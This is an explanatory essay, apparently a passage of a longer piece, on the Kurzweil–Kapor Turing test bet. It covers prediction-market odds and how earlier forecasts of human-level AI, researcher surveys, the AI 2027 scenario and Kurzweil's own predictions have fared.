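A bet on particular tasks doesn't require a machine to impersonate a human. In 2022 Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had criticised Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, offered Elon Musk a bet on a list of tasks that he thought AI would not soon manage. One was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that supporters raised the stake to $500,000 and that Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil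 and Kapor's, but Musk did not reply.

Marcus used some of his earlier examples in a later bet that runs to the end of 2027. A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide whether the tasks are feasible at modest cost. As a guide, that means about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The judges can take months and consult anybody they like. They can also count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, perhaps because it has no commercial value.

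This is a better measure of useful ability than the Turing test. Hiding mathematical ability doesn't improve a model's result, and a program can check whether a converted proof is valid. But "arbitrary proofs" might mean nearly all proofs or a fair sample, and judges who rule on something nobody has tried are themselves making a forecast. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet is stricter in this respect, because it requires a computer to take the test and the judges to vote.

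A list of tasks also covers only what its authors thought of. Machines might complete every item and still be poor at most jobs. The main advantage of Turing's idea is still that a judge can explore a weakness nobody had noticed when the bet was made.

### Odds and current status

Forecasters have disagreed considerably about who will win. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance at 60% in July 2025. In November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two other markets on the bet's test, at 52% and 55%.

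Some of the gap may come from how the questions are settled. The 60% market resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its traders must allow for a badly run test or a dispute as well as a machine that isn't good enough. The market prices also deserve less weight because traders have no real money at stake. All these figures predate the 15-minute results with GPT-5 and the models released in 2026, so they probably understate Kurzweil's chances now.

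Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a separate question about a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, had a median of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. The median is only seven months before Kurzweil's deadline, so even if it is right, a modest delay in AI progress or in organising the test could make him lose the bet.

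As of December 2026, neither man appears to have conceded, and there seems to have been no official session. Kurzweil can call one at any time if he pays for it, and an early failure would not lose him the bet. If nobody calls one sooner, the first official test will be the final session in 2029.

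## How past forecasts of human-level AI have fared

Kurzweil's bet may not be settled until 2029, but researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. If one forecasting method had clearly done better than the others, today's forecasts that use it would deserve more trust.

### Deadlines that passed

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by about 1997. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as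 expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

Few people knew more about AI than these three. They had seen early programs do well on problems with a few clear rules, such as proving theorems in logic, and they had no way to measure how much harder vision or conversation would be.

Their quotations appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists predictions that have failed or are still open. It leaves out the ones that came true, so readers can't use it to work out how often forecasters are wrong. It also counts I. J. Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before 2000 as a failure. A forecaster who gives each of several events a 60% chance should expect about four in ten not to happen, so one miss is little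 evidence against him.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

A fairer test would use every prediction researchers can find. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions going back to 1950, which two other researchers had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

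Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. People learn to predict well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who gives a date decades ahead gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that people can predict the progress of steady work fairly well, but not when new ideas will come. Forecasters who expect AI when computers reach a certain speed assume that no new ideas are needed, often without arguing for it.

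The experts' dates for human-level AI were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put its arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A date about 20 years away is close enough to attract interest, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

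The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at a date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

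Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecaster's occupation:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, forecasters still favored dates around 20 years ahead, except for those outside AI and futurism. The claim that experts predict the same dates as everybody else no longer held.

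AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which omits duplicates and other doubtful entries and contains 65 predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Those working on general AI may know more, or, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes, the most optimistic people may be the most likely to enter a field. The collection can't settle which explanation is correct, because it measures how much forecasters agree and can't measure their accuracy when human-level AI had not yet arrived.

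People who volunteer predictions in public may also be unusual. AI Impacts compared them with similar people who had answered surveys, and in about half the comparisons the survey respondents predicted later dates, typically by around a decade.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others a similar question about every occupation. Each respondent gave three dates with probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50%, alongside results from a similar 2016 survey.

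| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' predicted date for AI that can do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey included researchers from more publications, but their answers were similar to the rest. Yet the predicted dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, so researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their expectations about particular abilities.

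The two columns are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents put the automation of all occupations about 70 years later. In a preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, which would give a single date but would not show which answer is closer to what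 researchers believe.

Forecasts of even the same event varied widely with the wording of the question. Half the respondents estimated the chance that machines would be able to do every task within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The others estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years (about 2057), and the second group's within 17 years (about 2040). This 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but that shift is probably still real because both surveys used both wordings.

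Researchers have had mixed success forecasting nearer milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones and judged them about right overall as of 2023. But respondents in 2023 thought AI was 27 years from solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. It also reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

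The researchers apparently got the order wrong too. In 2023 they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house ten years before one could solve such a problem. This is a serious difficulty for any forecast of human-level AI, because the arrival date depends on the last task that machines learn to do, and people who misjudge which tasks are hard are unlikely to know which task will be last.

### Grading AI 2027

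*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes how AI companies might automate programming and then reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, in the scenario the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

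Overall, they estimated that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%. At 65%, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected them to take until mid-2030, because companies could not keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly.

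The overall figure depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them into categories, raised the original estimate from about 65% to 75%. Progress in the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the central projection of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they published, which contained an error. They were also grading their own work, though they published the spreadsheet so others could check it.

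Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace is a good result for such an aggressive scenario. But it mostly reflects the period before AI takes over AI research. The scenario's most important claim is that progress will then become extremely fast, which data from 2025 can't test.

### Who predicted recent progress best

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

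Todd, who writes about AI, included his own mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

The company leaders' success is less impressive than it looks. They see their own models months before anyone else, which helps them predict the next year but not the next decade. They also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so they might have predicted it whatever the evidence. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well.

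An earlier contest gave a similar result for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so most. Yet the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters did about as well as experts across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Those questions also covered subjects such as climate change, so general forecasting skill evidently did not keep superforecasters from misjudging AI.

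Forecasters have not underestimated AI progress on every measure, however. Epoch AI analysed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was seven points too high. But they expected leading AI companies to have annual revenue of $16 billion, when the true figure was about $30 billion. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an older Metaculus tournament in which forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated other measures, including growth in computing power.

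Epoch AI's results also show why accurate short-range forecasts may not help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Participants who expected it by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the scores don't help in choosing between the two views.

The forecasting methods with the best record extend a measured trend, such as the price of computing in Moravec's forecasts or a model's test scores, for as long as the trend continues. Forecasters still have to decide what level of the trend corresponds to human-level AI, and no method has a record of getting that right.

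### Kurzweil's record

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, which gave him a score of 86%. Some of his judgements were generous. He had predicted that a supercomputer would be capable of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2009, but none was until about 2012. When Newsweek raised this, he replied that Google's computers together amounted to such a machine.

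Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the predictions in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Volunteers rated just over 40% of its predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false. That is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but only half the score Kurzweil gave himself. In 2020 Armstrong organised a similar check of the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers rated more than half of them clearly false.

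Kurzweil has often been right about what would happen but too early about when. He expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009. If he made the same mistake about the Turing test, a machine will pass in the 2030s. But he has not kept putting AI about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as calling 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", although the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists a prediction by him that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. In 2016 the surveyed researchers' date for machines that could do every task was 32 years later than his date for the Turing test. The two milestones are different, but researchers' dates have since moved towards his.

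If a machine does pass in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for choosing the date so early and keeping to it, but the result would be weak evidence for his method. Forecasters have suggested dates across most of this century, so somebody was likely to be close. Kurzweil also reached 2029 through two errors. He expected cheap computers to match the brain much sooner than they did, and he allowed roughly ten more years to learn the brain's methods, which developers of language models didn't need to learn. These errors pushed his date in opposite directions, so he could win the bet because they cancelled out.
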